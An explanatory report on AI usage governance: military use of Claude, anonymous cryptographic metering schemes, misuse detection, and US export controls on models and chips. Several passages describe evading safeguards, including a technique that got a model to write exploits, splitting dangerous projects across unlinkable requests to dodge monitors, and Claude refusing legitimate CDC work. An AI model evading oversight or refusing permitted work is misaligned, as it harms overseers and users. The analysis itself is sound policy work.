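Anthropic had much less information than Microsoft. On 28 February 2026, the first day of US strikes on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 120 children, according to Amnesty International. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes him as saying, "we don't know exactly how these models were used."

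Targeting staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through another company's product, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and help match weapons to them.

Anthropic can't read the prompts the military sends to its models, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025, the military had used special national security models called Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms. The order says that a monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't access the scores, and the monitor can't block a request. Anthropic also can't change or shut down a model once the military has it. A partner's platform may well count tokens for billing, but no one could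 tell from the total what the military was targeting.

Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which had a reason to stress its lack of control. The government had accused the company of being a security risk because it might disable or alter its models during a war. In April, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had told an appeals court it had no "kill switch". The California court still treated the lack of access as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against it.

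Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude because of the way it and its partners had deployed the model. The commercial version has safeguards that monitor activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Stronger content controls would have given Anthropic more information about military use, but they could also have blocked legitimate work in the same way.

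Anthropic had general knowledge of military use. Two days before the strike, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the military's applications in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The company also had business contacts, and a Pentagon official stated in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an earlier operation. Such knowledge comes from conversations and contracts and doesn't extend to individual targets.

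Press reports were more specific. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude during the strikes on Iran for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile that hit a school was probably an American-made Tomahawk. None of this shows that Claude suggested the school as a target.

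It is unclear whether AI contributed to the strike on the school. The radio programme Science Friday discussed whether Claude might have misidentified the school, but noted that US officials considered it unlikely that AI was to blame.

The Pentagon's own investigation might resolve the question, but the department had still not released it as of June. According to Amnesty International USA, a Senate committee had voted to restrict the defence secretary's travel funds until he released it.

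Amodei also told Bloomberg that the use had not broken Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision and he thought this principle had been obeyed. The Next Web objects that he couldn't know this if he didn't know how the military had used the model. The objection is sound for this strike, because even if Amodei knew that military procedure requires a person to approve each target, that wouldn't show whether a person had done so in this case.

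Claude's complete prompts and outputs could show whether it had recommended the school as a target, but not how carefully an officer had checked the recommendation. An investigator would also need Maven's record of who approved the target and when, and the military's record of the strike.

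## Metering use without identifying the user

A detailed usage history helps a host investigate misuse but exposes innocent customers. The biology laboratory's prompts could reveal which diseases it is studying months before it publishes. Several cryptographic methods let a host enforce the laboratory's budget without learning which customer sent a request, or whether two requests came from the same customer. Cryptographers call such requests unlinkable.

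### Blind signatures and single-use tokens

The simplest method uses tokens that each work once. The laboratory identifies itself when it collects 20,000 tokens for the week, then hands over one with each inference. The host uses a blind signature, which lets it sign a token without seeing it, so it can't record which tokens it gave to whom, as it could with an ordinary signature.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 33, which keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The host's public key is the exponent 3, and its secret key is the exponent 7.

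1. The laboratory picks a random serial number, called a nullifier, here 5. It disguises the nullifier by multiplying it by the cube of another random number, here 2. The result is 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The host checks the laboratory's identity and allowance, then signs the disguised number by raising it to the secret power: 7<sup>7</sup> leaves 28.
3. The laboratory removes the disguise by dividing by 2. The result, 14, is a valid signature on 5.
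4. Later, the laboratory sends 5 and 14 with an anonymous request. The host cubes 14, gets 2,744, and finds that it leaves 5, so the signature is genuine. It checks that nobody has used the nullifier 5 before and records it.

The host saw 7 and 28 when it issued the token, and 5 and 14 when the laboratory spent it. Other nullifiers with other disguises would also have produced 7, so the host can't match the two events. Real systems use far larger numbers, typically 2,048 bits long.

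Privacy Pass, a protocol from the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force, works this way. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), from the web security company Cloudflare, considers using it to limit AI agents that visit websites, for example by issuing each user 100 tokens an hour. Cloudflare measured about half a kilobyte of traffic and 2.7 milliseconds of server time to issue each token, so the laboratory's weekly supply would take about 10 megabytes and 54 seconds.

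Single-use tokens have two more serious drawbacks. Once the host has issued them, it can't cancel one user's tokens. It can refuse a request that looks like an attack, but the attacker can still use the remaining tokens. And if each token covers one inference, a short question uses as much of the user's budget as a problem that takes 30,000 tokens of text to solve.

### Anonymous Credit Tokens

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) replace the stack of tickets with a single credential that holds a hidden balance. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, give the example of a customer who buys 1,000 credits and spends 50. If the laboratory were that customer, the protocol would work as follows:

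1. **Issue.** The laboratory picks a random nullifier and sends the host a commitment to it, which is a number that fixes a value without revealing it. The host signs the commitment together with the balance of 1,000 credits.
2. **Spend.** The laboratory reveals the nullifier, offers 50 credits and proves that its credential contains at least that many. It also sends a commitment to the remaining 950 credits and a new nullifier.
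3. **Refund.** The host checks the proof, makes sure that the old nullifier is unused and records it. Suppose the request costs only 20 credits. The host adds the unused 30 to the hidden balance and signs the result, which gives the laboratory a new credential worth 980.

In general,

new balance = old balance − credits offered + credits returned

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) uses reserve-and-settle accounting with a balance that the host can't see. The August 2025 version, by Schlesinger and Katz, returned the part of the balance that a customer hadn't offered, but it couldn't return unused credits from the amount offered. The 2026 version can, which makes ACT much better suited to language models, whose replies vary in length.

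The laboratory shows that it has enough credit by using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the numbers behind it. It commits separately to each binary digit of the balance that would remain after spending, then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together the digits represent the correct balance. If the laboratory tried to spend 50 credits from a balance of 40, it would have −10 left. In the protocol's modular arithmetic, −10 is equivalent to a positive number too large for the permitted digits, so the proof would fail.

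| Step | What the laboratory knows | What the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Its nullifier and its balance of 1,000 | The laboratory's identity, the 1,000 credits and a commitment |
| Spend | Its old balance, its remaining 950 and its new nullifier | The old nullifier, the 50 credits offered, the prompt, the time and the network address |
| Refund | Its new balance of 980 | The 30 credits returned and a commitment to the new balance |

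Even a host with unlimited computing power couldn't use the cryptography to link the spending of credits to their issuance, but it could still use other clues. Schlesinger and Katz warn that ACT doesn't hide network addresses, the amount spent or the timing of requests.

It also doesn't hide the "context", a label that stays with the credential through every refund. A host might use the label to record the week of issue. Everyone who receives credits in the same week should then have the same label, because a host that secretly gave each customer a different one could link all of that customer's requests.

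The refund step also creates practical problems. The laboratory can't spend from a credential again until the previous request has finished and the new credential has arrived. An agent that sends ten requests at once would need ten credentials, with the budget divided among them. If the connection fails after the host has recorded the nullifier, the laboratory loses its whole balance unless it can collect the refund later, so the host has to keep refunds available for a while.

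Anonymous metering takes little computation compared with running a large model. Cloudflare measured about 1.8 milliseconds of server time and 2 kilobytes of traffic per spend and refund, for credentials holding up to 1,000 credits.

### Rate-limiting nullifiers

An ACT host rejects a credential that someone tries to spend twice. A rate-limiting nullifier also exposes the user's secret key as a penalty.

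Let s be the user's secret. For each allowance, such as one inference, the user's software derives a different number a from s and the allowance's position in the sequence. It also converts the message into a number x. With each request, the user reveals x and the value of

y = s + ax

This is the equation of a line with slope a, and each request reveals one point on it. Suppose s = 7 and a = 3. A request with x = 2 gives y = 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. The host sees the point (2, 2), which doesn't determine the secret because every possible secret from 0 to 10 has a slope that fits. For example, s = 1 with a = 6 would give the same point, as would s = 4 with a = 10.

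If the user spends the same allowance on a different message with x = 5, then y = 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves 0. The host now has a second point on the same line, (5, 0), and can work out the slope:

a = (0 − 2) / (5 − 2) = −2/3

Modulo 11, −2 is the same as 9, so a = 9/3 = 3. The host then finds the secret from the first point:

s = y − ax = 2 − 3 × 2 = −4

Modulo 11, −4 is the same as 7.

Each request also carries a nullifier computed from a. Reusing an allowance repeats the nullifier, so the host can recognise the reuse. Each allowance has its own slope, so an honest user reveals only one point on each line. Resending an identical message after a dropped connection is safe because it repeats the same point.

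The user also has to supply a zero-knowledge proof that y comes from a registered secret and the correct slope. Otherwise a dishonest user could make up a value for y. Real systems use numbers far too large for the host to test every possible secret.

### Anonymous credits for AI models

*ZK API Usage Credits*, a 2026 proposal by Crapis and Buterin, describes how to sell anonymous access to AI models using rate-limiting nullifiers. It relies on a smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. The program runs on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers.

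1. The user chooses a secret, registers a hash of it with the contract and deposits an amount D.
2. For each request, the user takes the next ticket from a sequence numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The user proves in zero knowledge that the secret belongs to someone on the contract's list and that enough credit remains.
3. The server checks the proof and the ticket's nullifier, then runs the model.
4. The server signs a refund for the difference between the maximum price of a request and its actual cost. The user keeps the refund privately and counts it towards later requests.

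If C is the maximum price of a request, i is the ticket number and R is the total of all refunds so far, the user has to prove that

(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R

Suppose a user deposits $100, the maximum price of a request is $1 and each request costs 20 cents. Without refunds, the user can make only 100 requests. With a refund of 80 cents after each one, the user can make 496. The last 80 cents stay unspent because they don't cover the maximum price of another request.

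The proposal has two penalties. Anyone who catches a user spending one ticket on two messages can recover the user's secret and claim the deposit. A second deposit covers breaches of the provider's rules, such as a request for help building a weapon. The server can have this money destroyed but can't keep it, so it gains nothing from false accusations. The contract records penalties publicly, so outsiders can see how often a provider imposes them.

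Crapis and Buterin's description of the second penalty leaves out how the contract would find the right deposit. The server gives the contract the nullifier of the offending request, but an honest user's nullifier doesn't reveal whose deposit it belongs to.

The scheme also doesn't cap one person's use, because nobody checks identities when users register and anyone can get more credit by making another deposit.

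### Objections to the proposal

A former machine learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face objected in the online discussion that the server could still link requests by their characteristics. These include the size of each refund, the length of the reply, and how long the model took to start and finish. Over many requests, software could group similar ones and attribute each group to one user.

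The engineer cited a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models. vLLM answered faster when it had recently processed the same opening text, so an observer could time its responses to tell whether two requests shared their first eight tokens. This timing test scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. vLLM's developers have fixed the flaw, but other servers that share stored text between users could leak information in the same way.

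The engineer's remedy was to sell replies in a few fixed sizes, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, each at a flat price. A user who needed 300 tokens would pay for 512. No refunds would be needed, and all requests of one size would look the same on the bill. The server also couldn't overstate the actual cost of a reply, a practice that an anonymous user can't easily dispute. The engineer estimated that users would pay 20% to 40% more because of unused tokens, and added that hosts would still need to pad replies to hide differences in timing.

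Crapis responded with an alternative that lets replies vary in length. The server adds each refund to an encrypted running total, which the user carries from one request to the next. This simplifies the user's accounting but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the server still knows each refund and can measure the length and timing of each reply.

The alternative also created a new way to link requests, because the server would receive the same encrypted total that it had signed the time before. In a simulation, the engineer used these totals to reconstruct each user's full chain of requests. Crapis then changed the design so that the user disguises the total again each time. For now, users of this version can no longer send several requests at once.

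Anyone can see a deposit's amount, time and paying address on the blockchain. These details don't show which requests the user made, but they can limit who could have sent them. If only three people have deposited money, the server has a one-in-three chance of guessing who sent any request. One participant suggested a simpler design for users who could deposit anonymously, in which each user keeps a running account with the server. Another replied that the server could then link all the requests in that account and build a profile of the user.

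Other participants argued that the writing style or facts in prompts would identify people anyway. The former Hugging Face engineer agreed that this was a problem but considered it separate from hiding payments, and suggested protecting the text with enclaves. The concern extends beyond AI services, as IETF (2026) minutes list a presentation on large-scale online de-anonymisation at a research meeting in July.

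### What the host can no longer detect

A host can still check the content of each anonymous request and refuse it. It can also look for misuse within a conversation, because a chat program usually sends the earlier messages again with each new one. But the host can no longer combine evidence from separate conversations.

Suppose a filter flags 5% of requests from people probing a model for dangerous information and 1% of requests from everyone else. One flag raises the odds that the sender is a prober fivefold, which is rarely enough to justify a penalty. With a history of 100 requests per customer, the host can look for customers with at least five flags. If the flags are independent, about 56% of probers would have that many, but only about 0.3% of other customers would, so five or more flags would raise the odds about 160-fold.

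Anthropic could attribute more than 12,000 attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to one laboratory because it could link the attempts to each other. With unlinkable credits, it might have noticed that such attempts had become more common, but not that one laboratory was responsible. Unlinkable credits would also let a user split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions without opening several accounts.

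*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft design for programs that visit websites, allows a limit on the number of requests each program makes. It rules out lists of banned users and audits of a particular program's behaviour, since both require the website to recognise a returning visitor.

The lack of a history also protects lawful users, because nobody can look up, steal or demand a profile that the host never had. Whether this is worth the lost evidence depends on the model. If a model can do serious damage only through a single, clearly dangerous answer, a filter on each request catches much of what a history would. A history is more valuable when the main danger is long hacking projects or distillation, where each request may look ordinary.

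### Possible compromises

A host can check identities when it issues credits and then let people spend them anonymously. It would know that the laboratory received 20,000 credits this week, but not which requests used them. The check makes it harder for one person to collect many budgets, provided it is hard to fool, but it doesn't stop people from passing credits on. ACT has a procedure for doing so safely, in which the holder spends zero credits, receives a new credential, and gives it to someone else. The host can't connect the new credential to the old one.

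An identity check could also give trusted customers higher limits without revealing who they are each time. Schlesinger (2026), in *ACT Update*, describes a credential that contains a hidden access tier as well as a balance. The maximum cost of one request depends on the tier:

maximum per request = α × tier + β

If α is 100 and β is 50, a customer in tier 1 could spend up to 150 credits on one request and a customer in tier 3 up to 350. The customer proves that the request is within the limit without revealing the tier to the host.

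Revocable credentials let the host act on what it sees in a request. Schlesinger explains in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that an ACT issuer can revoke a credential by refusing to return a new one after a spend. The user loses the remaining balance, but the host never learns who they are. Cloudflare considers it risky to block someone over a single request, because signs of an attack may appear only across many.

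Cloudflare therefore suggests deducting more credits for suspicious requests, so that the hidden balance roughly reflects past behaviour. Suppose each customer has 1,000 credits, and an ordinary request uses 1 credit while a suspicious one uses 50. If the filter mistakenly flags 1% of an honest customer's requests, each request uses about 1.5 credits on average, and the customer can make about 670 requests. If it flags 30% of an attacker's requests, the average is 15.7 credits, and the attacker runs out after about 64 requests. The host can do this without linking any requests. Honest customers whose work looks suspicious, such as researchers who study viruses, would also run out much sooner.

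Revocation and higher charges last only until the next issue of credits, because the host knows that someone misused a credential but not who, and so can't refuse that person a new one. Issuing smaller budgets more often lets the offender return sooner. If the host revokes a credential on Monday, the offender may have to wait until the following week when the budget is 20,000 credits a week, but could return on Tuesday when it is 2,857 credits a day. Daily budgets still help, as short leases do, when the host learns the offender's name from another source, such as a police report.

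| Compromise | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check at issue | Limits how many credits each person obtains | Someone else may use the credits |
| Small budgets | Limit the credits left after the host identifies an offender | An offender whom the host can't identify gets new credits sooner |
| Refusal to return a credential | Ends use of the remaining balance | The offender can return at the next issue |
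| Higher charges for suspicious requests | Make repeated suspicious requests expensive | Honest users whose work looks suspicious pay too |
| Deposit that the provider can destroy | Makes a breach of the rules costly | The contract has to find the right deposit without identifying the user |

For a model with moderate risks, a host could reasonably combine an identity check, a weekly ACT balance and a rule that deducts more credits for suspicious requests. This would cap each person's supply of credits and make repeated probing use them up faster, without linking lawful users' requests to one another. It would not suit the most dangerous models, because their hosts may need to reconstruct what one customer did over several months.

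### What people use today

Single-use tokens are already in everyday use. According to Mozilla (2026), Apple introduced its Private Access Tokens, which are based on Privacy Pass, in 2022. Each user gets a limited, renewable batch of tokens to show to websites. The tokens are meant to help websites decide which visitors to admit, not to ration use of a language model.

Credentials that hold a balance are at an earlier stage. The latest version of the ACT draft is dated 13 February 2026 and was due to expire on 17 August. A companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), fits ACT into Privacy Pass. Both drafts are individual proposals, not IETF standards. In May, Schlesinger planned further changes by the IETF's July meeting, including more flexible refunds. Cloudflare and Google have explored using ACT to limit AI agents, and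 Cloudflare has published a working demonstration where an agent receives three credits and spends them to read a pizza menu.

A rival design, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), lets a user make a fixed number of unlinkable requests from one credential, including several at once. The IETF's Privacy Pass group adopted it in February 2026 but stopped work on it on 22 July because the group couldn't develop an attractive version whose requests would stay unlinkable against a quantum computer, according to the history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). Schlesinger and Katz say that ACT would keep users' requests private even against a quantum computer, but one could break the protection against forged credits.

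Cloudflare and the teams behind the Chrome, Edge and Firefox browsers are also developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). TechSpot (2026) compares them to a reusable result from a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from programs, and says they wouldn't reveal the visitor's identity to the website. A passage of the proposal quoted in the forum thread *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox developing Next-Gen Privacy Pass* mentions private AI searches as a use. Account holders would receive tokens with rate limits and perhaps private quotas for tasks of different sizes.

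Crapis and Buterin's scheme is still a proposal. Developers at Zeko, a blockchain project, have built a demonstration of most of it, but they left out the anonymous rate limiting and the penalties because these would have made the proofs slower and more complex.

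## Who sets the limits and under what authority

Somebody chooses the limit that each meter enforces. A provider may set one because its servers are full or because it wants customers to pay more, and it may set another to prevent misuse. An employer may set one to control its staff's spending, and a government may impose one by law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that Claude Fable 5 came under all four kinds of limit within a month of Anthropic releasing it on 9 June 2026.

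| Who set the limit | How it restricted Fable 5 | What a user could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for capacity or revenue | Some subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and then had to use paid credits | Pay |
| The user's employer | Staff with standard Enterprise accounts could use it only if the employer turned on credits | Ask the employer |
| Anthropic, for safety | Filters blocked requests that resembled help with a cyberattack | Accept an answer from an older model |
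| The US government | An order barred all foreign nationals from using it | Wait |

Anthropic did not explain why subscribers could use only half of their allowance on the model. The reason could have been a shortage of processors, pricing or both.

A quantity limit can serve all four purposes without any change to the software. Suppose the biology laboratory's budget on a hosted model falls from 20,000 inferences a week to 5,000. The host may be short of processors, the laboratory's finance office may have lowered its own cap, the host may suspect a user of probing for dangerous information, or a regulator may have ordered cuts for all biology customers. In each case the server counts requests and refuses any beyond 5,000. The large providers all return error code 429, "too many requests", when a customer exceeds a rate limit, and the code doesn't show who chose the limit or why.

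The laboratory needs to know the reason for the limit to choose the right remedy. It could pay for more capacity, ask its finance office, show the host that its work is legitimate, or challenge the regulator. If any customer can pay to exceed the limit, safety is probably not its main purpose.

Motives can also overlap. A cap that slows distillation helps to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, and it also protects the provider from competitors.

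Users can't ask about a limit they don't know exists. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company backed away from the limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Those limits concerned what the model could do, but a host could also hide a limit on how much a customer can use the model, for example by slowing that customer's replies.

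### What providers can already enforce

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms that act on deployed models and shows to what extent they exist. Six monitor use, seven verify what providers report, and seven enforce rules. Ansari checked them against academic papers and documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by 22 May 2026, and reviewed AWS less closely.

| Rating | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
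|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token accounting, rate limiting, suspending a customer's access |
| Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | 2 | Attestation that a model ran inside an enclave |
| Requires R&D, about 5 to 10 years | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each inference |

Ansari classifies rate limiting as deployable, the top rating, because all four providers already use it to bill customers, prevent abuse and allocate capacity. The rating means that a major provider sells or runs the underlying technology, not that a regulator could trust the results. Token accounting gets the same rating, although a dishonest host could falsify its counts.

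Ansari assessed trustworthiness separately for each combination of four kinds of adversary (the developer, the host, the user and anyone who modifies the model) and three levels of capability. Of the 12 combinations, rate limiting was adequate in two, partly effective in four and irrelevant in six. No mechanism was adequate against a host with the resources of a state, so a government can limit private hosts more easily than anyone can limit a government that runs its own models.

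The ratings are mostly Ansari's own judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Agreement was 0.74 on a scale that penalises near misses less and 0.53 on one that counts every disagreement equally. With only seven mechanisms rated twice, one more disagreement would have lowered both scores noticeably.

### What the law limits

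The compute thresholds that Ansari surveyed do not cover inference. The European Union's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order that has since lapsed, and an emerging British code of practice all base duties on the compute used to train a model. The AI Act applies to most models that a company uses only internally, but Ansari finds that its requirements for running such models are still undeveloped.

Ansari's earlier survey of hardware controls describes a scheme by Egan and Heim for controlling access through customer identification, modelled on banks' customer checks. A cloud company would establish who owns and runs a customer and ask what it wants the computing for. The company would also count the customer's chip-hours (one chip used for one hour) and raise a warning when they reached a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. It would not look at the customer's code or data.

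A customer can avoid the warning by dividing its work among several companies. If the threshold is 1 million chip-hours and the warning comes at 500,000, a customer that buys 400,000 chip-hours from each of three companies uses 1.2 million without triggering a warning. The companies would have to share their counts to notice.

The 2023 executive order aimed to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A narrower version appeared a year later in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Under this policy, a buyer in China must screen its customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau also can't exceed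 half the number shipped for use in the United States.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would have faced few restrictions, while most other countries would have had allocations capping the total computing power of the chips they could import. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The allocations would not have limited inference, because a country could have run its imported chips continuously without using more of its share.

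In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. In November 2026, it formally removed most of the framework in the same rule that introduced controls on remote access (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Before the November rule, a Chinese company could rent computing power abroad that it couldn't import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover cloud computing.

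The new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An NVIDIA H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

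Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by spreading chips across sites. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold restricts a customer's computing capacity, not how much of it the customer uses. A customer with 760 chips is within the threshold whether it runs them all week or leaves them idle. If each chip averaged 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, together they could perform about 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a week. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, that is enough for roughly 460 million inferences of 2,000 tokens each, or 23,000 times the biology laboratory's weekly budget.

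| Legal lever | Status in December 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold in the EU AI Act | In force | Nothing directly; it places duties on developers |
| Identity checks by US cloud companies | Order revoked in January 2025 | Access to computing |
| Country allocations | Never enforced; formally rescinded | Chips, with separate controls on some model weights |
| Conditions on chip exports to China | Issued in January 2026 | Chips, and remote access to them |
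| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chips, according to who will use them remotely |

None of these levers sets a budget of inferences or tokens.

### A model withdrawn for 19 days

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to a model already in service for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier in two versions: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

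The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A host can enforce a rule selectively only if it knows which users the rule covers. Anthropic could not determine nationality from the token counts in its usage records.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used other models. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, and the government did not publish evidence for its view.

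Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such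 letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but it had never before applied one to every foreign national in the world.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that provided for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models. Just Security notes that the order expressly creates no licensing scheme, and argues that a compulsory one would need authority from an existing or new law. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government soon afterwards also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. OpenAI complied, but according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), it objected to making such government vetting a long-term norm.

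Critics therefore describe the arrangement as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) bases this argument on the events of June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) bases it on the framework, which the administration reportedly completed in August without publishing it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or who had seen it.

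### The case for central limits, and the cost of dependence

Unlike any single provider, a government can bind every company under its jurisdiction at once, so a customer whom one host refuses can't simply move to another. It may also know of threats from intelligence that it can't share, and it doesn't lose sales when it restricts a model. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, even while it protested against the June order.

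A central limit is effective because it leaves users few alternatives, but for the same reason a mistaken one does more harm. In June, Anthropic's customers could still use its older models or a competitor's. If the government had restricted all comparable models together, attackers would have had fewer alternatives, but so would hospitals, programmers and security teams. Both groups could still have used open-weight models.

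Users in other countries are the most exposed, because they have no vote and usually no legal standing in the country that decides. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes an expert who expected the order to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. Moving the servers to the users' own country doesn't solve this. Ansari cites research that separates three kinds of control over computing: where the machines are, the nationality of the company that runs them, and the nationality of the company that made the chips. If the biology laboratory and its data centre were in Singapore, local law would govern the data centre, but the US government could still restrict an American host or its supply of American chips.

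Central limits can also treat similar users differently. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters. A Brazilian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. BIS cites the risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited users, and it can probably hold an American parent company to account more easily. But the location of a company's headquarters is only a rough indication of what the company will do. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) also uses headquarters to restrict Chinese companies, whose subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are located.

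When the government doesn't explain its decisions, it is hard to rule out unequal treatment. The government had been in dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the June order was meant to punish the company. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial, and the restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later counts somewhat against it, since OpenAI was not part of the dispute. If the government had published its reasons, outsiders could have compared the two cases.

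### Criteria, notice, appeal and shared authority

Published criteria would let a provider predict what might trigger a restriction, and let others check whether an authority applied it consistently. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the approach in June as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed scoring each technique for bypassing safeguards on four points:

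- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same work. But a company shouldn't be the final judge of its own product, so an outside body would have to do the scoring. Publishing the criteria also helps people who want to evade them. If the published threshold is 12 million units, a data centre's operator knows exactly how much it can rent out. An authority can reduce this problem by publishing the grounds for a restriction while keeping its detection methods secret.

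Notice means telling affected users who set a limit, why, and when it will end. A host could include these facts in the message it sends when it refuses a request. Advance notice can be unsafe because an attacker could use the remaining time, but an explanation afterwards is usually safe. The US government gave Anthropic no advance notice in June. In November, it gave existing data centres 90 days and invited public comments for 60 days, although the rule took effect at once.

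An appeal needs a deadline and a decision-maker who did not impose the limit. Anthropic had to negotiate with the government that had issued the order, and its customers had no part in the process. Court review may be slow, while users can lose access within hours, so an emergency restriction could expire after a fixed term, like a lease, unless the authority gave reasons for renewing it. With a 14-day term, the June order would have expired on 26 June unless the government had justified an extension.

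Sharing authority, for example by requiring several signatures for a renewal, guards against abuse by one party, but only if the signatories are independent. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule that BIS issued. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". All three bodies answer to the same president, so a court, a regulator that the president can't dismiss at will, or an allied government would be a stronger check. To keep the process fast in an emergency, one authority could impose a short restriction and a second, independent one could decide whether to extend it.
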